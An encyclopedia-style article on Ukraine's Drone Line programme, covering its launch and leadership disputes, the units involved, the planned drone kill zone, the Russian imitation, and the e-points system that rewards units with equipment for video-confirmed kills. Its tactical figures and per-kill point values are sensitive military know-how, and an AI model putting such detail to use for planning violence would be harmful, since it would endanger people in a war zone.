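# Ukraine's Drone Line: a project to build a drone kill zone along the front

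## What the Drone Line is and who runs it

The Drone Line is a Ukrainian military project that enlarges the country's most effective drone units and places them behind the infantry along the front. Defence Minister Rustem Umerov announced it on 9 February 2025, almost three years into Russia's full-scale invasion. The aim is for drones to find and strike any Russian troops who approach the front. Soldiers call the ground where this happens the kill zone. The official plan is for it to extend 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the contact line, where the forward positions of the two armies face each other.

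The Drone Line works like a support programme. Chosen units receive money, equipment and recruits but keep their own commanders and ways of fighting. The project is not a separate military unit or a single delivery of equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One year of the ‘Drone Line’ initiative*. The ministry measures the project's size in crews, small teams that each operate one set of drones. By spring 2026 there were more than 1,000.

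### Why Ukraine turned to drones

When the project began, Ukraine's main problem was a lack of soldiers. Many infantry units were severely understrength and artillery shells were also scarce, according to a Long War Journal article from the time, *Ukraine bets on unmanned systems with expansion of best drone units*. Drones partly made up for both shortages. The most common attack drone is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot steers by the video from its camera. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, attributed two-thirds of Russian equipment losses in January 2025 to drones, and almost half to FPV drones alone.

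Ukrainian military sources estimate that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that once took dozens of soldiers in trenches, according to *Game of drones* by the Polish research institute OSW. The estimate comes from the side that wants to build such units, and OSW expects drones to complement artillery and missiles but rarely replace them. Ukraine is still short of soldiers. A year after the Drone Line's launch, Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, described a front line that Ukraine increasingly held with machines.

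Drones were already everywhere by 2025, so the project was justified by the uneven quality of drone units rather than by the usefulness of drones in general. Line brigades, the ordinary ground brigades that hold a stretch of front with infantry, began to form their own strike-drone companies in 2023, and many of these have since become battalions. The Long War Journal noted that the better drone units account for a disproportionate share of the hits and waste less in getting them. According to people in the Ground Forces command cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *The Drone Line* (2025), Russian troops push through where a weak brigade stands, and the strong brigade beside it then has to retreat too, or the enemy will get behind it. A strong drone unit behind the weak brigade might prevent this. Lieutenant Colonel Kyrylo Veres, who commanded one of the first units in the project, said in Euromaidan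 Press' *Nothing like 2022* that its purpose was to sharply reduce Ukrainian losses.

### Three attempts to launch it

The idea predates the name by more than a year. A participant told Ukrainska Pravda that the organisers proposed a similar concept in late 2023 to Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief. By that time, the first experimental drone crews had grown into companies and battalions. Zaluzhnyi liked the plan and everyone supported it, but nobody had signed the launch orders when he lost his post on 8 February 2024. His successor, Syrskyi, had no time for new projects at first because he faced a reshuffle of the army's leadership and Russian preparations for attacks on new fronts.

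Two days before that change, President Volodymyr Zelensky had ordered the government to create a separate drone branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi took command of it on 10 June 2024. The second attempt to launch the Drone Line came that summer, and there are two incompatible accounts of why it failed.

A source in the leadership of the defence forces told Ukrainska Pravda that the president's wartime headquarters decided to launch the project immediately after Sukharevskyi's appointment, but the new branch turned it down. The branch wanted to strike 60 to 100 kilometres behind the front and had no interest in the nearest 10 to 15. According to OSW, however, Sukharevskyi initiated the Drone Line and Syrskyi, who underestimated drones at the time, blocked it.

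Both versions are weakly sourced. The only source for the first is an anonymous member of a leadership that was on bad terms with Sukharevskyi. The second comes from a few unreferenced sentences in a footnote, and part of it does not fit the chronology. OSW also credits Sukharevskyi with initiating the drone branch in the summer of 2024, but the president had ordered its creation that February. A forerunner of the Drone Line had already reached Zaluzhnyi in 2023, so Sukharevskyi at most revived the idea.

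The hostility between the two men is much better documented. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Syrskyi resented Sukharevskyi, whom the president had elevated from brigade commander. Sukharevskyi had to defend the concept of his branch in Syrskyi's office nearly ten times, and in his first months he was sent back to the front when he should have been building the branch. The paper's summary is consistent with both accounts: at first the branch had little interest in fighting at the front line, and soon afterwards bureaucratic manoeuvring left it no time to do so.

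The third attempt bypassed the branch. Late in 2024, officials, the army command and the commanders of drone units concluded that the Ground Forces could host the project, since most of the strongest drone units already served there. Major General Mykhailo Drapatyi had taken command of the Ground Forces that November, according to Hromadske. The organisers approached the commanders of the best units, and some agreed while others refused.

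On 2 February 2025 the five who had agreed published a joint video calling on people to join a project named Drone Power. A week later it had become the Drone Line, with Drapatyi responsible for it. One of the people involved told Ukrainska Pravda that the minimum objective was to stop the Russian advance completely. Three months later, Ukrainska Pravda judged that most of the plan was still theory and that the units were growing more slowly than intended. An officer in one unit gave the end of 2025 as a tentative date for the full launch.

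### What Fedorov and his ministry did

The Ground Forces' launch statement, reported in dev.ua's *A drone for every makitra of the yablik*, names the president as the Drone Line's initiator and the Ground Forces command, the State Border Guard Service, the Defence Ministry and the Ministry of Digital Transformation as its coordinators. The military commanded the units, and Drapatyi was the general responsible for the project. Later coverage often ties the Drone Line to Mykhailo Fedorov, who headed the Ministry of Digital Transformation, a civilian ministry, when the project began, but his role was limited. According to Ukrainska Pravda, his ministry also contributed people to the support team, alongside the Defence Ministry and the Ground Forces.

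Zelensky nevertheless rated Fedorov's contribution highly. When he proposed Fedorov as defence minister on 2 January 2026, he called him "deeply involved in the issue of the Drone Line" (Denisova, 2026, *Zelensky proposes appointing Mykhailo Fedorov as defense minister*). As minister, Fedorov became the project's most visible promoter, and in April 2026 he presented its results to the public (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine's Drone Line units strike every fourth enemy target*).

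### The units

The organisers chose the first five units largely from a ranking. Ukrainian drone units earn e-points for hits that video confirms, and they exchange the points for more drones and other equipment. The ranking of units by points sits on Delta, the military's digital system for tracking the battlefield. All five founders had started small during the war and grown quickly, and four of the five have moved up in size or status since the launch. (The army's units, from small to large, are the company, the battalion, the regiment and the brigade.)

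| Founding unit | Where it came from | February 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-2 (20th) | A battalion of the 54th Mechanised Brigade | Regiment | Brigade |
| Achilles (429th) | The drone battalion of the 92nd Assault Brigade | Regiment | Brigade |
| Rarog (427th) | The drone battalion of the 24th Mechanised Brigade | Regiment | Brigade |
| Magyar's Birds (414th) | Its own rapid expansions; a regiment until late 2024 | Brigade | Brigade |
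| Phoenix | A strike-drone company of the Border Guard's 3rd Detachment | Regiment | 3rd Border Guard Detachment |

Magyar's Birds kept its rank but grew a good deal, though how much depends on the starting point. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, a major with the call sign "Magyar", said in December 2024 that it would triple. A member of the Drone Line team told Ukrainska Pravda in spring 2025 that it had tripled since the points system began. In October Brovdi spoke of a doubling, with a new component for long-range strikes, according to ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025).

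The growth hurt the brigades that lost their drone pilots. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the 54th suffered most. Its infantry found it significantly harder to hold their positions after K-2 left, even though the project's stated purpose is to protect infantry. The paper's reporting doesn't show whether K-2 did more good as a larger unit than it had inside its old brigade.

Umerov had called the five only a first phase. In spring 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone Line* listed seven more units that the project supports, all of them in the Unmanned Systems Forces:

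- the 412th Brigade "Nemesis"
- the 59th Assault Brigade "Steppe Predators"
- the 9th Brigade
- the 411th Brigade "Hawks"
- the 413th Regiment "Raid"
- the 424th Battalion "Svarog"
- the 1st Unmanned Systems Centre, which ArmyInform identifies as the former 14th Regiment

The list may be incomplete, since the ministry introduces it with the word "including". The ministry also doesn't clearly distinguish member units from supported ones. On the same page, it credits an identical share of hits first to units "within or supported by" the project and then to Drone Line units, so it is hard to tell whose hits the figure covers.

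### From the Ground Forces to the drone branch

In its first months, the project left Ukraine's best drone units outside the country's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. "We don't understand it ourselves," a source in the branch told Ukrainska Pravda. It looked to the source as if the state had created the branch to give the president good publicity, and had now created the Drone Line for the same reason.

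The complaint came from the organisation that had been passed over, and the commanders of the five units disagreed with it. They said they fully understood why Sukharevskyi would not lead the project, given that three of the five units had come out of Ground Forces brigades. Still, there was some reason to suspect a publicity exercise. Ukrainska Pravda itself compared the Drone Line with the Offensive Guard, a heavily advertised recruitment drive under the President's Office that expanded nine assault brigades before Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Those brigades did not decide the offensive, but the drive brought in soldiers and left the National Guard considerably stronger.

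The arrangement lasted only a few months. On 3 June 2025 Ukraine's leadership replaced Sukharevskyi with Brovdi as commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, as the Kyiv Independent's *Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces replaced* reported. OSW dates the appointment to July, but June is more likely to be right because the Kyiv Independent covered the announcement as it happened. Sukharevskyi became deputy commander of the Eastern Operational Command, and Drapatyi became commander of the Joint Forces in the same round of decisions.

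Umerov said Brovdi was chosen for his success with one of the best units, which the whole command should now share. Syrskyi praised Brovdi's experience and said he could already see results, according to *Syrskyi on appointment of Brovdi as commander of Unmanned Systems Forces*. OSW's interpretation is that Syrskyi did not want to work with Sukharevskyi, who had his own standing in the army, whereas Brovdi, a businessman until 2022 with no support in the defence establishment, would depend entirely on the commander-in-chief. The friction between Syrskyi and Sukharevskyi is well documented, but the motive for picking Brovdi is OSW's inference, and Brovdi's record as head of Magyar's Birds would explain the choice just as well.

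The Drone Line moved to the Unmanned Systems Forces with Brovdi. After his appointment, the forces announced a new grouping of drone units under him, with a single chain of command and a common approach to tactics, the Kyiv Independent reported. By early 2026 the Defence Ministry was describing the project as part of that grouping, in an announcement that appears in Glavnoe's *Kill zone up to 15 km*. That spring the ministry listed K-2, Achilles, Rarog and Magyar's Birds as units of the Unmanned Systems Forces, while Phoenix still belongs to the Border Guard.

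### The upheaval of 2026

Most of the people above the project changed within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Zelensky dismissed Fedorov on 15 July, after six months as defence minister, in a reshuffle that began with the prime minister's resignation. Zelensky gave no public reason that day. *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted a Kyiv political analyst on alleged friction with Syrskyi and on resistance to Fedorov's plans for the military. *Dismissed Defense Minister Fedorov Accuses Syrsky of Blocking Reforms and Dividing Ukraine* (Kostezh and Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that Fedorov accused Syrskyi of blocking reforms the day after his dismissal. At the end of the month Fedorov called the conflict ideological, not personal, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s former defense minister Fedorov says he had no personal conflict*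 (2026).

The reason Zelensky eventually gave was that Fedorov could not work with Syrskyi. Fedorov believed that his overhaul of military procurement had also played a part. China Daily's *Ukraine approves new defense minister* (2026) reports both explanations, which concern the running of the army and the ministry in general and do not mention the Drone Line.

Soon afterwards, on 21 July, Zelensky replaced Syrskyi as commander-in-chief with Drapatyi, the general who had launched the Drone Line. In *Major General Mykhailo Drapatyi takes command of the army*, Kovalenko attributes the change to the political crisis. According to the Armed Forces of Ukraine, Drapatyi named scaling up unmanned systems among his top priorities. *Drapatyi instead of Syrskyi*, a commentary on the appointment, credits him with getting drones, electronic warfare and intelligence to work together when he earlier commanded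 troops in the south. Yevhenii Khmara, previously acting head of the Security Service, became acting defence minister, and parliament confirmed him on 19 August by 312 votes to two.

Fedorov turned down an offer to become deputy prime minister for military innovation because he would accept only his old post, according to Meduza's *Zelensky offers former Ukrainian defense minister Fedorov deputy prime minister post* (2026). His last reported post is as an adviser on innovation to the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto. Meduza's *Mykhailo Fedorov, fired as Ukraine’s defense minister, agrees to become an advisor* (2026) reported that he agreed to the role on 28 August and said his main work remained in Ukraine.

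Brovdi was still commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces in September, when Revishvili (2026) interviewed him for *Robert Brovdi, Commander of Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces, on Ukrainian Strategy*. The branch also seems to be still growing. Stanovych (2026), in *Second drone brigade in two months*, reported from unofficial sources that the branch was forming two new brigades, the 445th and the 446th.

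It is less clear whether the Drone Line still exists as a named project. The Defence Ministry was still recruiting and publishing results under that name in spring 2026, but reports from after the change of command refer to the branch and its commander instead. The units are fighting either way, but they may no longer have their own programme and budget.

Drapatyi reportedly wants drone forces outside Brovdi's control. In October the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, in *Драпатый создал еще одну структуру ВСУ по беспилотникам в обход Бровди* (2026), wrote that he had approved a separate drone directorate in the Ground Forces to develop drone units in line brigades and army corps. The story comes from an unnamed Russian security source of the news agency TASS, which has strong reason to portray the Ukrainian command as divided, so the story needs Ukrainian confirmation before anyone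 relies on it.

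## How the kill zone is meant to work

To create the kill zone, reconnaissance crews watch the ground beyond the contact line from the air and report targets to strike crews, who attack them with drones. The infantry hold the positions in front and deal with anyone who gets through.

A kill zone needs other crews and support besides FPV pilots. Brovdi calls the right mix a "borshch recipe": crews for attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones, plus electronic warfare, signals intelligence, supply and remote minelaying. In an interview that Levytska summarised in *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km* (2026), he said a unit with all of these can fight almost independently.

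### Bands of ground at different depths

In spring 2025 Oleh Huit of Rarog, one of the founding commanders, described to Ukrainska Pravda a kill zone 50 kilometres deep, with bands at 5–10, 10–15, 10–20 and 20–50 kilometres. (The second and third bands overlap, so one figure is probably a mistake.) Each band has its own reconnaissance crew, which calls for a strike as soon as it sees a target. The aim is to stop infantry from approaching, disrupt their supplies, destroy the artillery that supports them and hit depots and air defences further back.

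Dmytro Oleksiuk of Phoenix instead divided the zone by target. The nearest 5 kilometres should be mined throughout and empty of Russian troops. At 10 kilometres his crews would destroy all supply traffic, and at 15 they would knock out artillery. His zone is close to the official depth of 10 to 15 kilometres, while Huit's 50 kilometres matches what Ukrainska Pravda calls the maximum plan, a goal for later.

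The zone must also offer no shelter. A soldier on the Novopavlivka front told the paper that houses, basements and ruins in front of Ukrainian positions had to be destroyed, because Russian troops could dig in there and Ukraine was not planning to counterattack. The plan therefore includes demolishing what is left of some front-line villages.

The defence forces had calculated that most Russian losses fell within 5 kilometres of the contact line. They wanted most losses to occur at least 10 kilometres out, and ideally 15 or 20, where crews could hit infantry still on its way to the front. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026) reports that Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, who commands the 7th Corps near Pokrovsk, said an infantry fighting vehicle could once bring 20 to 30 soldiers close to his positions. One hit on a full vehicle can do as much damage as many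 hits on soldiers walking separately.

Planners worked out how many crews of each type a kilometre of front would need to stop an advance completely, but Ukrainska Pravda does not give the numbers. They must be large, because a single crew is slow. According to *The Kill Zone of Modern Warfare* (Shumlianskyi, 2025), an operator can launch one drone every 10 to 15 minutes and hits the target 20 to 40% of the time. That comes to roughly one or two hits an hour. Many drones also share the same few radio frequencies, so crews have to take turns. A large enough assault can outnumber the drones ready to fly.

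Shumlianskyi also thinks the name is misleading. In the American field manual he cites, a kill zone is the place where an ambushing force concentrates its fire. The Ukrainian version is a high-risk area where soldiers of both armies sometimes stay for months without being hit. He argues that the zone depends mainly on reconnaissance and coordination, and that artillery with enough shells could in theory fill the drones' role.

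### A second line that stays in place

The organisers also wanted drone units to form a second line behind weak brigades and stay there. Previously, commanders had moved the best drone units around to plug gaps. One of the project's developers told Ukrainska Pravda that whenever one brigade replaced another, things collapsed at first and serious problems followed until the new brigade adjusted.

A drone unit that stays on one sector avoids this. Its pilots learn the terrain, and its electronic warfare crews learn where and how to work. Yurii Fedorenko, the commander of Achilles, added that the unit can fight from prepared positions and study the enemy opposite thoroughly. In time, the developer said, such a unit would start to train the line brigades in front of it and widen its stretch of front.

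By January 2026 the second line existed on part of the front. Brovdi said the 12 units of the Unmanned Systems Forces were present on 30% of the front and worked for the corps commanders there, but only six or seven kept up the pace he wanted (Business Insider, *Ukraine's drone forces commander says his pilots are hitting Russians*, 2026). Ukrainska Pravda had expected the units to concentrate on the hardest parts of the front, above all in Donetsk Oblast, but Brovdi now planned to cover all 1,200 kilometres, as Gusiev reported in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*.

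There is much less evidence about the fixed sectors. Working for a particular corps would make it easier for a drone unit to stay in one place, but Brovdi's figures do not show how long any unit has done so.

### Who decides how deep the drones strike

A corps commander whose trenches are under attack wants drone crews to help against the nearest Russians, while drone units want to hit them further out, which is the project's purpose. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), the Unmanned Systems Forces can directly support ground units but typically do not answer to the corps commanders responsible for the front, which can cause friction.

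In practice the corps commanders seem to have prevailed. In the month to late January 2026, Brovdi's crews hit Russian soldiers an average of 1.44 kilometres from the contact line. According to Business Insider, drone operators would rather engage them about 10 to 16 kilometres out, as they gather for an assault. Brovdi complained that the corps commanders would not release his units to work at the proper depth, even though each had many hundreds of other crews.

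He was replying to criticism from Ryan O'Leary, an American who had led a company of mostly US volunteers in the 59th Brigade until the summer of 2025. O'Leary argued that Ukrainian crews had become fixated on hitting individual infantrymen because those hits look impressive on video and earn points. He said nobody was attacking Russian supplies 10 to 40 kilometres behind the front, and nobody was responsible for protecting the same depth on the Ukrainian side. Russian crews, he said, targeted vehicles, communications and Ukrainian drone teams, and the front gave way when those were gone. He proposed assigning each depth to a particular branch of the armed forces.

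Brovdi answered that he had too few crews. He needed at least three times as many to reach further, and his existing crews would mostly have to stay near the contact line. He also disputed that his forces had forgotten other targets. The plan was for infantry to make up 30% of their hits, and the actual share was 39%.

Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer in O'Leary's old brigade, thought that O'Leary was essentially right but that the remedy had become harder to carry out. In 2023 the brigade constantly watched Russian supply routes near the village of Pervomaiske. It sent FPV drones to search areas of 5 to 7 square kilometres for vehicles, without a specific target. Since then, Russian forces had learned to jam the usual video signals and to shoot down Ukrainian reconnaissance aircraft within 15 to 20 minutes. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid the jamming, but they are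 expensive.

The evidence supports O'Leary on the danger to Ukrainian supplies. In July 2025 the authorities closed parts of the road between Dobropillia and Kramatorsk to civilians because of Russian drones, although the road ran 25 to 54 kilometres from the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). In the month of his post, Russian drones were hitting several vehicles a day on the highway from Pokrovsk to Pavlohrad, about 50 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 29, 2026* (2026). But he exaggerated how much Ukraine neglected Russian supplies as a target. Most of the hits in the history of Brovdi's forces were on equipment and supply routes, at depths of roughly 4 to 15 kilometres.

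Brovdi is probably right that more crews would help. In Euromaidan Press' *Kholodnyi Yar commander*, the commander of the 93rd Brigade also said Ukraine needed more drones to disrupt the areas where Russia prepares its assaults. But Brovdi's complaint about the corps commanders weakens the claim that the whole problem is resources. If corps with hundreds of crews still ask his units to strike nearby infantry, priorities matter too, and tripling the number of crews might just produce more strikes close to the trenches.

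The corps have started to work on coordination. In January 2026 the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Drone Coordination Center Strengthens Defense of Pokrovsk* (2026) described a centre that had been bringing together drone units of the Ground Forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, the navy, the National Guard and the air assault troops for more than a month. Brovdi said his forces would move "in full strength" to greater depths once most corps could cover the ground near the contact line on their own, as Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine's Drone Commander Says Three Eliminated Russian Battalions a Day* (2026).

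### Holding ground with very few infantry

The corps commanders had good reason to worry about their trenches. In August 2025 some sectors had as few as six Ukrainian infantry per kilometre, where a battalion of several hundred would normally stand. *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* (Axe, 2025) attributes this figure to the analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman, who gave it after a visit, and puts the overall shortage at about 100,000 trained infantry. The density had hardly changed by October 2026, when Lee said in NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) that many places had fewer than ten soldiers per mile, or about six per kilometre.

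The infantry are too few to stop an assault themselves. Lee described them as spotters who hide underground and report Russian movements to the drone crews behind them. A battalion commander of the Azov Brigade said in NV's *Azov commander says drones and artillery hold front without infantry* (2026) that some sections have no infantry at all and rely on surveillance and fire.

A small, hidden position can hold out with this kind of support. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) describes two positions a few hundred metres apart that Maurin's volunteer platoon helped to hold near Pokrovsk in January 2025. One was a large open trench whose location the Russians knew. The first eight men from the platoon to enter it were out of action within a day, and the next four within ten minutes. The other was a pair of holes in the undergrowth, each with three riflemen,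 and a drone brought them ammunition and water. It held for ten days while drones and artillery harassed the attackers. Maurin does not build a doctrine on this one case, but it shows that concealment can matter more than numbers.

Russian commanders adapted by sending fewer people at a time. Since 2025, their main form of attack has been infiltration by groups of one to three soldiers, who slip past Ukrainian positions, gather behind them and then attack a strongpoint, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). The two armies' positions become mixed as a result. Lasiichuk said the groups in his sector follow covered terrain and wait for weather that keeps drones down. According to Euromaidan Press, 60 to 70% of infiltrators die before they reach Ukrainian lines. Enough can still survive to form a threat.

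In August 2025, small Russian groups advanced 15 kilometres in the Pokrovsk direction. In RBC-Ukraine's *We lack manpower to hold every meter of the front*, Viacheslav Shutenko, who commands the drone battalion of the 44th Brigade, blamed the advance on a lack of people and dense summer foliage. Both the infantry and the drone units were understaffed, and even dozens of reconnaissance drones could miss an assault group among the trees.

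Pokrovsk later fell to a combination of infiltration and drone strikes on its supply roads. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* adds that Russia had to commit many troops there at the expense of other sectors. Meduza's *Ukraine's drones have opened a summer window of opportunity behind Russian lines* (2026) reports that up to 130 Russian soldiers had infiltrated Kostiantynivka by July 2026, and that Ukrainska Pravda saw this as a repeat of the pattern before Pokrovsk's loss.

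Drones have therefore made a thin front line possible but not secure. Shumlianskyi warned in June 2025 that resistance crumbles once attackers get through or suppress the drone operators, because nobody is left in the trenches and the drone teams have to fight at close range. Resistance had already crumbled in this way by the time he wrote.

### The Russian Drone Line

In the summer of 2025 Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army began its own experiment under the same name, partly in response to the Ukrainian project. The Russian Drone Line did not create new units. It gave the army's existing strike-drone crews fixed shares of its 32 kilometres of front, so that they could support an offensive together when previously each regiment or brigade had looked after its own area. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives the details:

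| | First echelon | Second echelon | Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance past the Ukrainian forward positions | 0–5 km | 5–10 km | More than 10 km |
| Purpose | "Total clearance" | Finding and hitting supply traffic | Deeper targets |
| Sectors | 10, about 3 km wide | 8, about 4 km wide | None at first |
| Crews from | The army's drone units | Mostly special forces, reconnaissance and artillery | Rubicon |
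| Authorised personnel | 165 | 293 | Not given |

The scheme included 560 drones a day, apparently for the second echelon alone: 360 ordinary quadcopter FPV drones, 111 with fibre-optic cables and 89 Molniya fixed-wing drones.

By the end of the summer, the whole Center Group of Forces, which included the army, had adopted the system, with 60 sectors in the first two echelons. It added 22 sectors beyond 10 kilometres for Rubicon and special forces, and capped use at 4,000 FPV drones a day. By autumn it had about 1,700 drone crews, the densest concentration on the Russian side. The 6th Combined Arms Army near Kupiansk drew its bands differently, with the deepest at 25 to 35 kilometres, and used about 170 crews. Ukrainian units facing it considered the system effective.

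The Russian version assigned each depth to specific units, much as O'Leary later proposed for Ukraine. It was also easier to introduce, because Russian commanders were dividing up crews they already controlled. But the Center Group left out some of the naval infantry and other units in its area, and its many drone crews did not produce a breakthrough that autumn.

Rubicon, the elite drone organisation that attacked the deepest targets, contributed heavily to Russia's progress in 2025. It developed ways to hunt Ukrainian supply vehicles during the fighting in Russia's Kursk Oblast early that year, then used these methods around Pokrovsk. The Institute for the Study of War believes Rubicon had lost much of its effectiveness by early 2026. Ukraine had been targeting its operators since at least August 2025, and rapid expansion was probably lowering the quality of its recruits and training.

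Russia has continued to expand its drone forces anyway. In November 2025 it announced that it had officially established a separate drone branch. A year later, Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) listed eight brigades, six attached to regional groupings at the front and two in the high command's reserve. According to LB.ua's *A 25-km exclusion zone on both sides* (2026), Brovdi said that the number of Russians working with drones had risen from 86,000 at the start of 2026 to 114,000 about four months later, with a target of 168,000 by the end of the year. He acknowledged that some of the figures might be inflated.

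### The kill zone by autumn 2026

The dangerous strip along the front has become far deeper than it was when the Drone Line began, and it now extends about equally far on both sides. Estimates vary with the sector and with what people count as dangerous:

| Date | Depth on each side of the contact line | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.5–2 km | Ukrainian sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War |
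| June 2025 | 5–7 km | A drone battalion sergeant quoted by Shumlianskyi |
| August 2025 | At least 10 km | Ukrainian sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War |
| May 2026 | 15–25 km | Institute for the Study of War |
| May 2026 | 25 km or more | Brovdi, quoted by Levytska |
| October 2026 | About 16–32 km | NPR |

Brovdi based his estimate on the frequency and density of drone strikes recorded in a shared battlefield system, not on how far a single drone can fly. Lasiichuk expected the zone in his sector to reach 30 kilometres by the end of 2026. Movement inside the zone is slow and dangerous. A spokesman for the 59th Brigade told NPR that one group needed four hours to walk a kilometre because it had to hide whenever it heard a drone.

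By this measure the project's official depth of 10 to 15 kilometres is out of date. But there is little sign that the project has achieved its original aim of killing Russian infantry further away. In the interview where he gave the 25-kilometre figure, Brovdi said his forces still hit Russian soldiers at an average of no more than 1.5 kilometres from the front line. This may be partly because the zone has grown. Vehicles can no longer get near the front, so soldiers approach on foot in twos and threes and are hard to find until they are close.

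Ukraine has had more success against supplies. From May 2026 its drones attacked trucks on the highway between Mariupol and Donetsk, more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Russian sources also reported strikes at over 160 kilometres on the coastal road towards Crimea. The Institute for the Study of War noted that on 21 May the Russian-installed governor of Kherson Oblast restricted civilian truck traffic on the route to Crimea.

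Units that the Drone Line supports have taken part in "middle strikes" on targets behind the Russian front. Arab News' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) showed soldiers of the 1st Unmanned Systems Centre launching drones at depots, field bases and air defences. Zelensky said in May that such strikes had quadrupled since February. By August, according to *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (Arhirova, 2026), Brovdi was calling the attacks on Crimea the first phase of a campaign to make the peninsula useless to Russian forces as a staging ground.

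Units outside Brovdi's forces also carry out deep strikes. The National Guard's 1st Azov Corps said in April that it had cut all Russian supply routes around Donetsk. Babel's *Is there a strategic breakthrough at the front* (2026) predicts that the strikes will force Russian convoys to drive further and make assaults harder to supply, but that they are unlikely to change the course of the war by themselves.

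## How units are chosen, paid for and rewarded

Drone Line units get their drones through ordinary state deliveries, with extra project funding, and in exchange for e-points. Nearly all Ukrainian drone units can earn e-points, so the points scheme is much bigger than the Drone Line.

### From a hit to a new drone

The Ministry of Digital Transformation began the scheme as a pilot in August 2024. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 it included more than 420 units, about 90% of the country's drone forces.

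To earn points, a unit normally needs two videos of each hit. The attack drone films its approach to the target, and a reconnaissance drone, often a small commercial quadcopter called a Mavic, films the result. The unit uploads both videos to Delta. Analysts in Kyiv review thousands of hits a day and class each target as hit or destroyed, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. dev.ua's *e-points 2.0* reports that a cabinet resolution of July 2025 gave the job of checking to Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency.

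The points go to the unit, not the pilot. Someone authorised by the unit logs in through Delta, checks its balance and orders equipment from Brave1 Market, an online shop run by the agency. The order passes automatically to DOT-Chain Defence, a procurement system where the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contract, pays the manufacturer and arranges delivery. Units have been able to order this way since August 2025. A year later they could choose from more than 1,100 items and had ordered $1 billion worth of equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*.

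The earlier version of the system was slower. Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commanded a drone assault company, told Shevko in June 2025 that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had already earned. Two months later, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025) gave an average delivery time of 10 days under the new system. The true average was probably longer, because only about a quarter of the orders by value had arrived and the figure could not yet include the slow ones. By August 2026 the average was seven days, but only for items in stock.

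### What a hit is worth

Officials now keep the values secret, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), but many have become public. The table combines figures from the BBC, DroneXL (2025), Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, and NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*.

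| Target | Mid-2025 | After September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 |
| Soldier wounded | Not published | 8 or 12 (sources differ) |
| Soldier captured | 10 times a kill | 120 |
| Drone operator | 25 | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher | Up to 50 | Up to 50 |

Some reports give different point values. DroneXL reported in August 2025 that a destroyed tank earned only 8 points. Shevko wrote in June that an infantryman was already worth up to 12. But Brave1 told the BBC in July that the figure was 6, and Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* dates the doubling to September.

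An example from Shevko's article shows how units turn hits into drones. Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, said his crew had recently taken out 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three vehicles. At 6 points each, the infantry alone would earn 66 points. A Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, required 43 points that spring, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators*, so the unit could order one and keep 23 points. But Denys said one of the two videos was often missing. The camera feed may cut out just before impact, or the reconnaissance drone may be busy directing artillery. If only seven of the 11 hits passed the check, the unit would have 42 points, one too few for a Vampire.

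Brave1 gave Petrov no current exchange prices, but the value of a point can be roughly estimated. Units earned 914,101 points in May 2026 and ordered just over UAH 5 billion of equipment in June. If they spent about as many points in June as they had earned in May, each point was worth about UAH 5,500 of equipment, and a unit earned about UAH 66,000 ($1,500) of equipment for killing a soldier. Units can save their points, so the true figure may be quite different.

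The point values have changed with the fighting. At first an infantryman was worth only 2 or 3 points, and some crews chased armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close. The reward rose to 6 after heated monthly meetings between Syrskyi and leading drone commanders. It was raised again later because Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and now relied on small infantry groups, according to Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

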